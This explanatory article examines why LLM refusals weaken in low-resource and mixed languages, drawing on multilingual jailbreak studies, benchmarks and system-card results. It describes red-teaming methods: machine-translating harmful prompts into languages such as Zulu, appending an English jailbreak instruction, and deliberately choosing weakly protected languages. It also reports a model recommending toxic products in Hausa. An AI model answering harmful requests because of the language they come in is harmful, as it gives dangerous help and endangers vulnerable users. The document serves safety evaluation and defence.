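# English-centred safety training and undetected failures on harmful requests in low-resource and mixed languages

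## What does a reader need to know about safety training, language resources and unknown unknowns?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer questions in dozens of languages. Developers train them to decline some requests, such as those for help with fraud or building a weapon, but this training relies mainly on English examples. A request that a model declines in English may therefore get a full answer in Swahili, Burmese or a mix of Hindi and English. The model can fail in this way without showing any uncertainty, and in a language that nobody at the developer thought to test.

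### How a model comes to refuse

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer repeatedly adjusts the model to better predict the next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous body of text. Much of that text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives examples of collections that draw on it, ranging from 300 billion to 7 trillion tokens. The pretrained model continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, since both occur on the web. Given a harmful request, it will often continue the text, because pretraining does not train it to refuse.

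The next stage is supervised fine-tuning. People, or sometimes another model, write good answers, called demonstrations, to a large set of prompts, and the developer trains the model to reproduce them. When a prompt asks for something harmful, the demonstration is a refusal. Some prompts only sound harmful, like a programmer's question about how to kill a process, and for these the demonstration answers the question.

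The next stage is preference training. The model produces several answers to one prompt, a person or another model picks the best one, and the developer adjusts the model to make similar answers more likely. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a separate scoring model on people's choices and then tunes the language model to produce answers that score well. Whoever or whatever compares the answers should prefer a refusal when the request is harmful, but not when it is harmless.

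The model learns to refuse in these two fine-tuning stages, and the part of them that deals with harmful requests is called "safety training". In red-teaming, people or programs then try to make the model misbehave, and the developer turns the failures they find into new training examples. Many companies also deploy the model with a guard model, a separate classifier that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe and can block them. A guard model can stop a harmful answer that the main model would otherwise give, but it was also trained on examples, so its coverage can have gaps too.

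Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* that a model learns its many languages in pretraining, but later safety training does not properly regulate what it can do in them. A model may have processed a lot of Bengali text without ever training on a refusal in Bengali.

### What the studies count

The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model refuses. It means little unless researchers report it separately for harmful and harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would score 100% on the harmful ones. Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, report both rates and subtract the harmless one from the harmful one. A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones scores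 80 on this measure, and a model that refuses everything scores zero.

The unsafe-response rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Papers also call it the attack, jailbreak or bypass success rate. It and the refusal rate need not add up to 100%, because some responses are neither refusals nor harmful. Deng and colleagues sort outputs into safe (refusals and harmless answers), unsafe, and invalid (incoherent or unrelated to the question). Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests in some language, declines 50, gives harmful answers to 20 and produces gibberish for the other 30. Its refusal rate is 50% and its unsafe-response rate is 20%. Counting every non-refusal as a failure would give a failure rate of 50%, even though only 20% of the requests got a harmful answer. The weaker a model is in a language, the more invalid answers it may give.

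### What makes a language low-resource

A low-resource language is one with little digital text to train on. To turn that into a rule, researchers need a number, and the obvious one, the make-up of each model's own training data, is usually not public. Aziz and colleagues therefore use a language's share of Common Crawl as a stand-in, with the same cut-offs as Deng and colleagues before them. Their 23 languages fall out like this:

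| Tier | Share of Common Crawl | Languages in Aziz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| High-resource | above 1% | English, German, French, Spanish, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Russian, Chinese, Japanese |
| Medium-resource | 0.1% to 1% | Arabic, Korean, Thai, Greek, Hebrew, Hindi, Persian |
| Low-resource | below 0.1% | Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Yoruba |

The tiers are only a rough guide to how much text a language has. English accounts for 42.1% of the archive's pages, according to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026), though only 18.5% of the world's people speak it. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, puts Indonesian at 1.10%, Korean at 0.84% and Khmer at 0.009%. Indonesian is in the same tier as English, which has about 38 times as many pages, but in a different tier from Korean, which has nearly as many pages as Indonesian.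 English has about 4,700 pages for every page in Khmer. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* also describes the web data for lower-resource languages as much noisier than the English data.

A language's share of Common Crawl is also a rough measurement. Common Crawl runs a detector that recognises 160 languages and can identify up to three per document, but its published percentages count only the first language returned, and only for HTML pages. A page that mixes Tagalog and English therefore counts towards only one of the two languages. A language outside the 160 has no share, even if many people write in it.

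A low-resource language can have many speakers. Deng and colleagues place Bengali in the lowest resource tier in their study, and they put its native speakers at 285 million.

Other researchers define resource levels differently. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) uses a 2020 taxonomy by Joshi and colleagues, which sorts languages into six classes by how much labelled and unlabelled data they have. Under that scheme, Hindi and Modern Standard Arabic are high-resource and Bengali is mid-resource. The paper's low-resource group consists of Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, also bases its language groups on Joshi's taxonomy. *M-GATE* places Korean and Arabic in its top tier, although Czech and Indonesian, one tier down, have more web pages.

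The same cut-offs can put a language in different resource categories at different times, because the web changes. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) classes Bengali as medium-resource using the Common Crawl thresholds, but just below lists it as low-resource when repeating the language list from Deng and colleagues' test set.

Researchers have no agreed definition of a "low-resource" language. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), an analysis of 150 language-technology papers, found definitions based variously on a language's political standing, its speakers and experts, the data and tools available, and how much say its community has over the technology. Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, counted 1,073 languages that researchers had called low-resource or something similar, with anywhere from a few hundred speakers to over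 a billion. Their index scores 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 on corpora, models, benchmarks, grammars, dictionaries and translated text, and 73.6% of them score below 10. By that measure, the six "low-resource" languages in the table, which at least have test sets, are far from the worst off.

Averages over "low-resource languages" are therefore not directly comparable between papers. None of these schemes is based on the number of safety-training examples used to train a model in each language, which is the number most directly relevant to refusal.

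### Code-switching

Code-switching means using two or more languages within one message or sentence, as many bilingual people do every day. Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues (2026) note in *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era* that linguists strictly reserve "code-switching" for changes between sentences and "code-mixing" for changes within one, but that many writers use the terms interchangeably.

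One harmless sentence is enough to separate it from its neighbours. Take "I need a big room":

- Translation puts the whole sentence into another language. In Hindi it becomes "मुझे एक बड़ा कमरा चाहिए".
- Transliteration keeps the language and changes the script: "Mujhe ek bada kamra chahiye" is still entirely Hindi, in Latin letters.
- Code-switching changes the language partway through: "Mujhe ek big room chahiye".

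That last sentence is also transliterated, and text that is both mixed and transliterated is very common online. Its grammar is Hindi, with the verb at the end, and two of its words are English. Linguists call Hindi the matrix language and English the embedded language. Transliteration adds another difficulty because people spell Hindi in Latin letters in many ways, and a model that splits text into tokens will split each spelling differently.

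Dialects are varieties of what speakers regard as one language. "What do you want?" is roughly "madha turid?" in Modern Standard Arabic and "ayez eh?" in the Egyptian Arabic spoken in Cairo. Writing only in Egyptian Arabic is not code-switching, but moving between it and the standard language arguably is. Gupta and colleagues include that case in their survey.

Natural switching also follows rules. A Spanish-English bilingual will not normally add the Spanish ending "-iendo" to the English verb "eat", because speakers do not switch languages between a root and an ending that cannot stand alone. Researchers who build mixed-language test prompts by swapping words automatically can easily break such rules and produce prompts unlike anything a bilingual person would write.

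### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a machine-learning system was trained on and those it meets in use. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) argue that a system facing such a shift should still perform well much of the time and should be able to detect when it is performing badly. They give the example of a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings, which makes many more mistakes on noisy ones and often reports high confidence in its wrong answers.

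A multilingual model has two training distributions, one for pretraining and one for safety training. Swahili may be well within the first and almost entirely outside the second. This is why a model can process a harmful request well enough to answer it and still not refuse.

A common assumption, called covariate shift, is that the mix of requests changes between training (*p*₀) and use (*p*\*), but the correct verdict on any given request stays the same. If *x* is a request and *y* the correct verdict (answer or decline), then *p*₀(*y*|*x*) = *p*\*(*y*|*x*). This looks reasonable here, at least where local law and custom do not alter the verdict, because a request for help with fraud is harmful in any language. Under this assumption, one possible repair is to weight each training example by *p*\*(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*), so that requests that are rarer in training than in use count for more.

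Suppose Swahili makes up one in 10,000 safety examples but one in 20 user requests. Each Swahili example then needs a weight of 500 to make the training data match actual use, so the model's behaviour on a twentieth of requests depends on the quirks of a handful of examples. Reweighting is impossible if there are no Swahili examples. Amodei and colleagues note that, in general, estimates weighted this way have very large, or even infinite, variance unless the distributions of training data and actual use are close together.

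They also warn that safety checks that depend on machine learning can fail silently when the inputs change, and a guard model is one such check.

### Known and unknown unknowns

Whether such a failure goes undetected depends partly on the model's confidence. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) divides a model's errors into known unknowns, where the model is wrong with low confidence, and unknown unknowns, where it is wrong with high confidence. The terms come from a 2015 article by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost.

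A company might use a guard model that labels each request safe or harmful with a confidence score, and have a person review every label below 80%. If the model wrongly labels a harmful English request safe with 55% confidence, the reviewer corrects it. But if it labels a harmful Yoruba request safe with 97% confidence, nobody reviews the mistake. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* describes the same arrangement with photographs of cats, where people check only the labels the model is unsure about.

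The company could raise the cut-off to 98%, but then the reviewer would have to read nearly everything.

A few confident errors are normal. If confidence scores are accurate, about three in every 100 verdicts given with 97% confidence will be wrong. The problem is when errors cluster, so that the figure holds across all traffic but is far off for one kind of input. Lakkaraju and colleagues assume that errors usually cluster this way when training data is biased. In their illustration, a classifier learns from pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour separates the two groups perfectly, so the classifier may come to rely on colour alone and then confidently label every white dog a cat. A language missing from safety training could lead to the same kind of error, but whether models are confident when they fail in that language has to be measured.

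Such errors can also go unnoticed for a long time. *Beat the Machine*, an earlier workshop paper on the same idea by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, contrasts credit-card fraud with hate speech. A cardholder eventually complains about a fraudulent charge, so the bank learns that its model missed it. When a filter passes a page of hate speech, its operator will usually never find out. Someone who wanted a harmful answer and got one is also unlikely to report it.

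Strictly, an "unknown unknown" is a case that a model gets wrong with high confidence. Writers also use the term more loosely for a weakness that the developer does not know exists, and they often confuse the two senses. Attenberg and colleagues address both, looking for confident errors and also asking whether there is some sort of hate speech that the model's developers never considered.

Whether a developer knows about a weakness is separate from whether the model's confidence scores show it. Published research has shown since 2023 that models answer harmful requests in Zulu, yet a model may still label a particular harmful Zulu request safe with 97% confidence. A review rule based on confidence won't catch that error, even if the developer knows about the general weakness. In other cases, a model's scores drop sharply on some language, but no one has looked at the scores for that language.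 A review rule can help there, provided somebody applies it.

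## Why are safety training and red-teaming done mostly in English?

English dominated the fine-tuning data of the first widely used chatbots. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* that about 96% of the prompts OpenAI used to build InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, were in English. They thought the real share might be 99% or higher, because their language detector made mistakes. About 40 contractors wrote the demonstrations and ranked the answers, and most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia.

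In its 2023 system card for GPT-4, a report on the model's risks and tests, OpenAI wrote that most of its alignment data was in English and that it had designed and tested its safety measures mainly in English, from an American point of view. That same year, Meta reported that 89.7% of Llama 2's pretraining text was English and that it had tested the model only in English. For Llama 3, in 2024, about 8% of the pretraining text was multilingual, and Meta also collected safety data in other languages.

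None of these figures is specific to refusals. InstructGPT's 96%, for example, covers requests of every kind.

### Where the imbalance comes from

Developers start tuning in English partly because pretraining text is English-heavy, so a pretrained model usually works best in English. Pretraining text can't be the whole cause, because English accounts for less than half of Common Crawl's pages but nearly all of InstructGPT's prompts. Most of those prompts came from OpenAI's customers, who wrote mostly in English. A developer that draws its training prompts from existing users will miss people who stay away because the product works badly in their language. This is an inference, but it would make the imbalance self-sustaining.

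Fine-tuning also needs a written policy on what counts as harmful, and guidelines for raters on how to apply it. American companies presumably draft these in English, though there is little public evidence about the drafting. The effect is easier to see in published lists of harms. In *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, a review of 37 benchmarks, Mustafa and Wu (2026) found that the developers of PolyGuard, a guard model for 17 languages, applied one list from the industry group MLCommons to all of them without checking it against local culture. The team behind another guard model, CultureGuard, replaced American Social Security numbers with India's Aadhaar numbers but kept the Western categories.

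IndoSafety, an Indonesian benchmark, identifies seven kinds of harm that the standard lists omit, including regional separatism and misinterpretation of Pancasila, Indonesia's founding philosophy. Whether a chatbot should refuse such requests is debatable, and an English list covers fraud or bomb-making well enough in any country. So English policies probably explain why some local harms go untested better than they explain why a model answers a plainly harmful request in Zulu.

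Another constraint is the supply of annotators, the people who write and label examples. For RTP-LX, a benchmark in 28 languages, researchers paid professionals between $19 and $54 an hour to adapt the text. AfriHate, a hate-speech dataset in 15 African languages, took the work of more than 20 institutions. Even a large group of contributors can be unbalanced. AraSafe's prompts were written by 110 native Arabic speakers from eight countries, but about two-thirds of the speakers came from Egypt.

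Cost can't be the whole explanation. In Mustafa and Wu's review, nine of the ten general-ability benchmarks focus on low-resource languages, compared with seven of the 27 safety benchmarks. They chose the ability benchmarks partly as examples of good method, so the real gap may be smaller. Still, researchers can evidently find people to write test questions in these languages. Safety researchers have done so less often, perhaps because the work means writing and reading harmful material.

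Translating existing English data is cheaper than writing new data in each language. Of the 37 benchmarks that Mustafa and Wu classified, eight were fully native-authored, two were fully translated from English and two were fully synthetic. The other 25 combined these methods. The test set by Deng and colleagues, for example, started as 315 English prompts. PolyGuard's 1.91 million training samples are 77% machine-translated, and the starting data for DuoGuard, whose developers claim support for 29 languages, was 81.4% English. The benchmark classification is approximate. When a second reviewer re-scored 12 of the benchmarks, agreement on how native their data were was only 0.21, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and Mustafa and Wu then tightened their definitions.

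Safety data is also unusually hard to translate. SafetyBench, a Chinese and English benchmark, reports switching to Baidu's translator because ChatGPT refused to translate unsafe content and sometimes altered unsafe answers. LinguaSafe cut translation errors in Bengali from 71% to 12%, but only by adding a language model and human editors to the machine translation. A developer that skips those steps saves money but gets data of doubtful quality.

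Developers also need a grader, usually another language model, to judge thousands of answers, and a grader that works in English may not work in other languages. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) describes a test led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute with government bodies from several other countries. The testers translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages and had people and a model judge the answers. In several languages the model's verdicts differed materially from the experts', most of all in Japanese and Telugu. Japanese has plenty of web text, so a grader's reliability depends on more than the amount of data in a language.

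Guard models can fail in a similar way. RabakBench, a study in Mustafa and Wu's review, tested them on languages used in Singapore and scored them with F1, which combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flagged items that are harmful. WildGuard, whose own benchmark is English-only, scored 78.89% on Singlish, a local creole based on English, and 2.32% on Tamil. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails fell from 66.50% on Singlish to 0.06% on Chinese. A team would need people who can read the language to validate either tool before relying on it outside English.

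The shortage of people is probably worst for the most dangerous subjects. To test whether a model gives real help with a biological weapon, a developer needs someone who can judge the biology, and testing in Tamil also requires native fluency. The Frontier Model Forum notes that each new language requires both subject expertise and native fluency. The pool shrinks further because the prompts and answers may themselves be dangerous, so a developer can't safely pass them to an unvetted translator or an online translation service. Export-control law may also limit who can see the material and in which country. The Forum gives no count of qualified people, so the size of the shortage is a matter of judgement.

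These causes probably reinforce one another. Without a grader that works in Yoruba, a developer can't easily tell whether Yoruba training data improved its model, which weakens the case for buying more. The evidence does not show how much each cause contributes.

### English in safety research

Developers draw on published research for their methods and tests, and that research is also mostly about English. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) surveyed nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024. They found them by searching for "safe" or "safety" in abstracts from the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). After reading the papers, they discarded the 28% unrelated to language-model safety and sorted the rest into English only, one other language, or several languages. If a paper didn't name its language,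 they checked the datasets it used.

English-only papers outnumbered the others by five in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Some of that increase reflects the growth of the field, since the same mix of papers produces a bigger gap when there are more of them. But Yong and colleagues also found that English-only work grew disproportionately. English appeared nearly ten times as often as Chinese, the next most studied language. The imbalance was greatest in research on alignment and jailbreaking, the two topics closest to refusal.

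Papers mostly studied other languages in large groups. Afrikaans, for instance, appeared in only one paper, which covered about 30 languages. A study that broad can show that a model does worse in Afrikaans, but it leaves little room to investigate why.

About half of the English-only papers (50.6%) never said that they studied English, while every paper on one or more other languages named the languages it covered. A developer reading about a new way to train refusals may therefore assume it works across languages when it was tested only in English.

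The survey's method could understate or overstate the dominance of English. Yong and colleagues chose ACL venues because they expected more languages there than at the big machine-learning conferences, so English may be even more dominant elsewhere. On the other hand, their search would miss a paper on offensive language in Arabic if it never used the word "safety", as might well happen. Papers on a single non-English language were 46% more likely than English-only ones to appear at a workshop instead of a main conference. Reviewers at the main conferences may be less receptive to them, but Yong and colleagues could not check this because they could not see rejected papers.

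### What developers disclose

Developers publish much less about the languages used in their safety training than about the languages their products support. Yong and colleagues looked at 24 models that had published reports and ranked near the top of Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. Twenty of the models had wide multilingual support, but only five of the reports described multilingual safety training and red-teaming. Some developers may have done such work without reporting it.

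The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, wrote in July 2026 that safety training "rarely occurs in non-English languages", and that where it does, it covers only a few high-resource ones. The Forum cites no study for this. Its members train many of the leading models, so the claim may rest on inside knowledge, but outsiders have no figures to check it against.

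Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it offered only to selected partners in April, gives separate results for seven languages on harmful and harmless requests. The table compares this model with an older one, Claude Opus 4.6. The unsafe-response rates are 100% minus Anthropic's "harmless response" rates, and the tiers are the Common Crawl tiers used by Aziz and colleagues.

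| Language | Tier | Unsafe responses, Mythos Preview | Unsafe responses, Opus 4.6 | Over-refusal, Mythos Preview | Over-refusal, Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | High | 2.36% | 1.63% | 0.03% | 0.39% |
| Chinese | High | 2.47% | 0.64% | 0.08% | 0.57% |
| French | High | 2.22% | 0.84% | 0.04% | 0.61% |
| Russian | High | 2.03% | 0.80% | 0.05% | 0.40% |
| Arabic | Medium | 2.10% | 0.29% | 0.05% | 1.09% |
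| Korean | Medium | 1.99% | 0.49% | 0.08% | 0.81% |
| Hindi | Medium | 1.94% | 0.41% | 0.06% | 1.11% |

Mythos Preview's best and worst languages, Hindi and Chinese, are only 0.53 percentage points apart. Anthropic puts the margin of error for all seven languages together at 0.12 points. If each language had the same number of prompts, the margin for one language would be about 0.3 points, so much of the spread could be due to chance.

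Opus 4.6 gave more unsafe responses in English than in any other language, the opposite of the usual worry. But in Arabic and Hindi, where it gave the fewest harmful answers, it also refused harmless requests nearly three times as often as in English. Some of its apparent safety in those two languages may therefore be general caution.

These are good results, but all seven languages are widely used and none is in the low-resource tier. Anthropic also ran harder tests on Mythos Preview, in English only.

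Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, covers the same seven languages and 16 policy areas but gives only combined rates. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation), the model responded unsafely to 5.33% of harmful requests and refused no harmless ones. With the system prompt from Anthropic's own chat product, it responded unsafely to 0.47% of harmful requests and refused 0.34% of harmless ones. Neither test included the extra safeguards Anthropic runs around the deployed model.

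A combined rate can hide differences between languages. If the prompts were spread evenly over the seven languages, an overall rate of 5.33% could mean 5.33% in each, or 37% in one and none in the others. Nothing suggests that Fable 5.1 is so uneven, and Anthropic traces most of its shortfall against the previous model to questions about illegal drugs, not to any language. But averages have hidden such gaps in older models. Yong and colleagues reanalysed harmlessness scores in ten languages and found that Vicuna, an open model from 2023, averaged 69.3 out of 100 but scored 18.4 in Bengali. ChatGPT had a higher average than Google's PaLM-2 (85.6 against 82.2) but a lower score in its worst language (62.6 against 70.1).

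Anthropic also measured Fable 5.1's general knowledge in 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa, and the model averaged 94.0%. But Anthropic's published tests of harmful requests don't include Yoruba. This may be because the knowledge test takes less effort. A computer can mark its ready-made multiple-choice questions against a key, whereas a person or a model has to read and judge each answer to a harmful request.

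The card gives little detail about training. Anthropic lists public web text, other datasets and model-generated text, with no breakdown by language. It hires workers through outside platforms to compare answers and red-team the model, but does not state their languages. Its newest top model, Claude Fable 5.2, followed in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of that model's system card, Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful differences from earlier cards in the training section.

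There is some pressure for change. According to the Frontier Model Forum, signatories of the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments in February 2026 recognised the need for stronger multilingual capabilities and for evaluations in under-represented languages and cultural contexts. The Forum's summary does not mention safety training, and five months after the signing, the Forum still described multilingual evaluation as limited.

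### Is it efficient to start with English?

Starting with English could be a reasonable use of a limited budget. Experts, raters and graders are scarce, so a developer that concentrates on one language can cover more kinds of harm in more depth. If the training carried over to every other language, repeating it in each one would mostly waste money.

Anthropic's even results across seven languages are consistent with such transfer but don't establish it, because Anthropic has not said how much safety training it did in each language. If it trained the model in all seven, the results show that safety training works in the languages it covers, but they are little evidence of what English training alone achieves. Meta tested for transfer when it built Llama 3 and concluded that safety learned in English did not readily carry over to other languages. Some languages benefited from training in others,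 while some needed more data of their own.

Even if safety training in English transfers well to other languages, developers still need to test in those languages, because a developer that never tests in Yoruba cannot know whether the transfer happened. Testing also needs far less data than fine-tuning. Deng and colleagues used 315 prompts per language. People who want harmful answers can choose which language to ask in, so a high average safety score offers little protection if the model is weak in one language.

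## How much protection is lost in low-resource languages?

In October 2023, two teams published the first large measurements, both testing the same version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. One team is widely cited for finding that GPT-4 gave harmful answers 79% of the time in low-resource languages. The other found a rate of about 10%. Most of the difference comes from which languages each team chose and how it calculated the rate.

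### The 2023 measurements

For *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach used Google Translate to put 520 harmful English instructions from the AdvBench test set into 12 languages. They gave each version to GPT-4, translated the answers back into English and labelled them by hand as "unsafe", "refusal" or "unclear". An answer counted as unsafe if it engaged with the request. The averages below are simple means of the published rates.

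| Group | Unsafe-response rate in each language | Average | Unsafe in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource | Zulu 53.1%, Scots Gaelic 43.1%, Hmong 28.8%, Guarani 16.0% | 35.2% | 79.0% |
| Mid-resource | Bengali 13.3%, Thai 10.4%, Hebrew 7.1%, Ukrainian 2.3% | 8.3% | 21.9% |
| High-resource | Hindi 6.5%, Arabic 3.7%, Chinese 2.7%, Italian 0.6% | 3.4% | 11.0% |
| English | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

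The 79% in the last column is the share of prompts for which at least one of the four translations got a harmful answer. Each prompt therefore had four chances to get one in the low-resource group and only one in English. No single language came near 79%. If GPT-4's failures in the four languages had been independent, the combined rate would have been 84%. The actual rate is close to that, so a refusal in one of these languages did little to predict what GPT-4 would do with the same prompt in another.

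When harmful requests were written only in Zulu, GPT-4 complied with 53% of them. The rate for Guarani was 16%, but GPT-4 refused only 18% of the Guarani prompts. The other 66% of its answers were unclear, and in many of these it only named the language or translated the prompt into English.

Deng and colleagues first ran a pilot with 15 prompts from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, machine-translated into 30 languages. ChatGPT's unsafe-response rate was about 11% in high-resource languages and 55% in low-resource ones. These prompts were unusually hard because OpenAI's testers had written them to get past the safeguards. For the main test set, MultiJail, Deng and colleagues added 300 prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming collection, and native speakers translated all 315 into nine languages. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 answered the prompts, Google Translate translated the answers into English, and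 GPT-4 graded them. In the pilot, GPT-4's grades had agreed closely with those of human evaluators, with an agreement score of 0.86 out of a possible 1.

| Model | English | Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese (high) | Arabic, Korean, Thai (medium) | Bengali, Swahili, Javanese (low) | Bengali alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.63% | 4.34% | 11.32% | 14.92% | 28.25% |
| GPT-4 | 0.95% | 3.60% | 4.13% | 10.16% | 12.7% |

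Later papers often repeat that harmful answers are three times as likely in low-resource languages, a ratio that uses Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese as the baseline. Compared with English, the rate was about 24 times as high for ChatGPT and 11 times as high for GPT-4. Bengali raises ChatGPT's low-resource average considerably. Without it, Swahili and Javanese average 8.3%, lower than the medium-resource group.

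The two studies agree well where they overlap. GPT-4's unsafe-response rate was 0.96% in one and 0.95% in the other for English, and 13.3% and 12.7% for Bengali. The studies used different prompts, and one used machine translation and human labels while the other used human translation and a machine grader. Their headline figures differ because of the any-language count and because protection was much weaker in Zulu and Scots Gaelic than in Bengali. By the same count, GPT-4's rate across Deng and colleagues' three low-resource languages is 22.9%.

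Wang and colleagues covered more kinds of harm in *All Languages Matter* (2023). Their benchmark, XSafety, spans 14 safety scenarios, including insults, crime and physical safety, in ten languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, reports that it holds 28,000 items. *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that all four models tested were much less safe outside English and did worst in Bengali, Hindi and Japanese. Japanese is a high-resource language, so having plenty of web text does not guarantee that a language is protected.

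### Accidental and deliberate exposure

Deng and colleagues distinguish two ways in which people get harmful answers outside English. They may write in their own language without knowing that the safeguards are weaker there, or they may choose a language because the model is less likely to refuse in it.

When someone gets a harmful answer without trying to bypass a model's safeguards, they are the person most likely to be hurt. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Inuwa-Dutse in which OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, working in Hausa, recommended toxic local products as safe for people. When someone bypasses the safeguards deliberately, the victims may live anywhere and speak any language. The Frontier Model Forum warns of this second case, in which people can exploit languages where safeguards are weak to get help with weapons or cyberattacks.

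The loss of protection depends on whether a person uses one language or is willing to try several. In 2023, a Bengali speaker using GPT-4 could get a harmful answer to 12.7% of Deng and colleagues' prompts in Bengali. A person who tried all nine of the study's languages could get one to 27.3% of the prompts from GPT-4 and 44.8% from ChatGPT. Better safety training in Bengali helps every Bengali speaker, but it does little to stop someone who can switch to Zulu.

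In their main test of deliberate misuse, Deng and colleagues attached a well-known English jailbreak instruction, a text written to override refusals, to every prompt. Across the nine languages, the unsafe-response rate was 80.92% for ChatGPT and 40.71% for GPT-4. Most of the increase came from the instruction, although people sometimes quote these figures as the effect of language. With an English prompt, the instruction raised GPT-4's rate from 0.95% to 28.25%, and changing the language added another 12 points. The amount of data in a language also made little difference when the instruction was attached.

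A test set of openly malicious prompts may not measure accidental exposure well, because a frightened teenager and someone planning a poisoning phrase things differently. Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj (2026) account for this in *AlbanianLLMSafety*, which presents 2,951 prompts written directly in Albanian. Prompts on self-harm, health and schoolwork take the viewpoint of a young or vulnerable user, while those on radicalisation and child exploitation take that of a malicious one. They have not reported any model's results on the set.

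### Newer and broader tests

Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. Among prompts that a model answered safely in English, the mean rate of unsafe answers after translation ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%.

Restricting the count in this way separates the effect of translation from weaknesses that the model already had in English. Suppose a model receives 200 harmful prompts in English and again in another language, with these invented results:

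| | Safe in the other language | Unsafe in the other language | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe in English | 112 | 48 | 160 |
| Unsafe in English | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 116 | 84 | 200 |

In the other language, 84 of the 200 prompts got unsafe answers, a raw rate of 42%. But 36 of those 84 also got unsafe answers in English, so translation did not cause those failures. Of the 160 prompts that got safe answers in English, 48 got unsafe ones in the other language, a conditional rate of 30%.

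A second model might answer 190 of the prompts safely in English but 57 of those unsafely in the other language. Its conditional rate is also 30%. If nine of the ten remaining prompts get unsafe answers in both languages, its raw rate is only 33%. The two models lose the same share of their English protection, but the second gives fewer unsafe answers in the other language. The conditional rate is therefore the better measure of how well safety training transfers, while the raw rate better reflects how often users get unsafe answers to such prompts.

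The conditional rate can also count ordinary inconsistency as language failure. If a model's answers vary between attempts, some prompts that it answered safely in English would get an unsafe answer on a second try, even without translation. The rate also ignores changes in the other direction, like the four prompts in the table that became safe.

Migone's results do not reliably show which model is best. The study scored the same answers with three versions of the conditional measure, all estimating the same quantity, and nine of the ten models changed rank depending on the version. Failures were concentrated in certain language families, and the pattern was similar across models. But machine translation also tends to break down in those languages, so Migone could not tell whether the shared pattern came from the models or from the translation. The differences between models in how they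 handled the language families remained after every control.

Migone, the sole author, is vice president of research and innovation at Welo Data, which sells multilingual AI training data, according to a company press release (Welo Data, 2026). The company had already issued a paper with nearly the same title, *Global Security Blind Spots*. Welo Data's article *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) describes a study with the same number of models and languages, recommends training on diverse data created by native speakers, and ends by offering the company's services. A large gap is good for the company's business, but that doesn't make the measurements wrong. The 2026 paper is also more careful than the marketing, since it reports both the translation problem and the unstable ranking.

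The earlier article gives details that probably also apply to the 2026 paper. Welo Data took prompts in 14 harm categories from existing test sets, translated them with commercial machine translation, and had people check samples of the translations. An automated grader then scored more than 210,000 answers, about 266 per model in each language. Unsafe-response rates rose by 20 to 25 percentage points in the models that lost the most protection. They rose by less than 6 points in some others, but only because those models were already unsafe in English. If the 2026 paper uses the same answers, as seems likely, its models are at least a year old.

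The article also compares language families. The odds of an unsafe answer were 60% to 90% higher in Niger-Congo languages, such as Yoruba and Zulu, and in Nilo-Saharan languages than in low-resource Indo-European languages. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 20% of answers in a low-resource Indo-European language were unsafe, the higher odds would imply a rate of 29% to 32% in the other two families.

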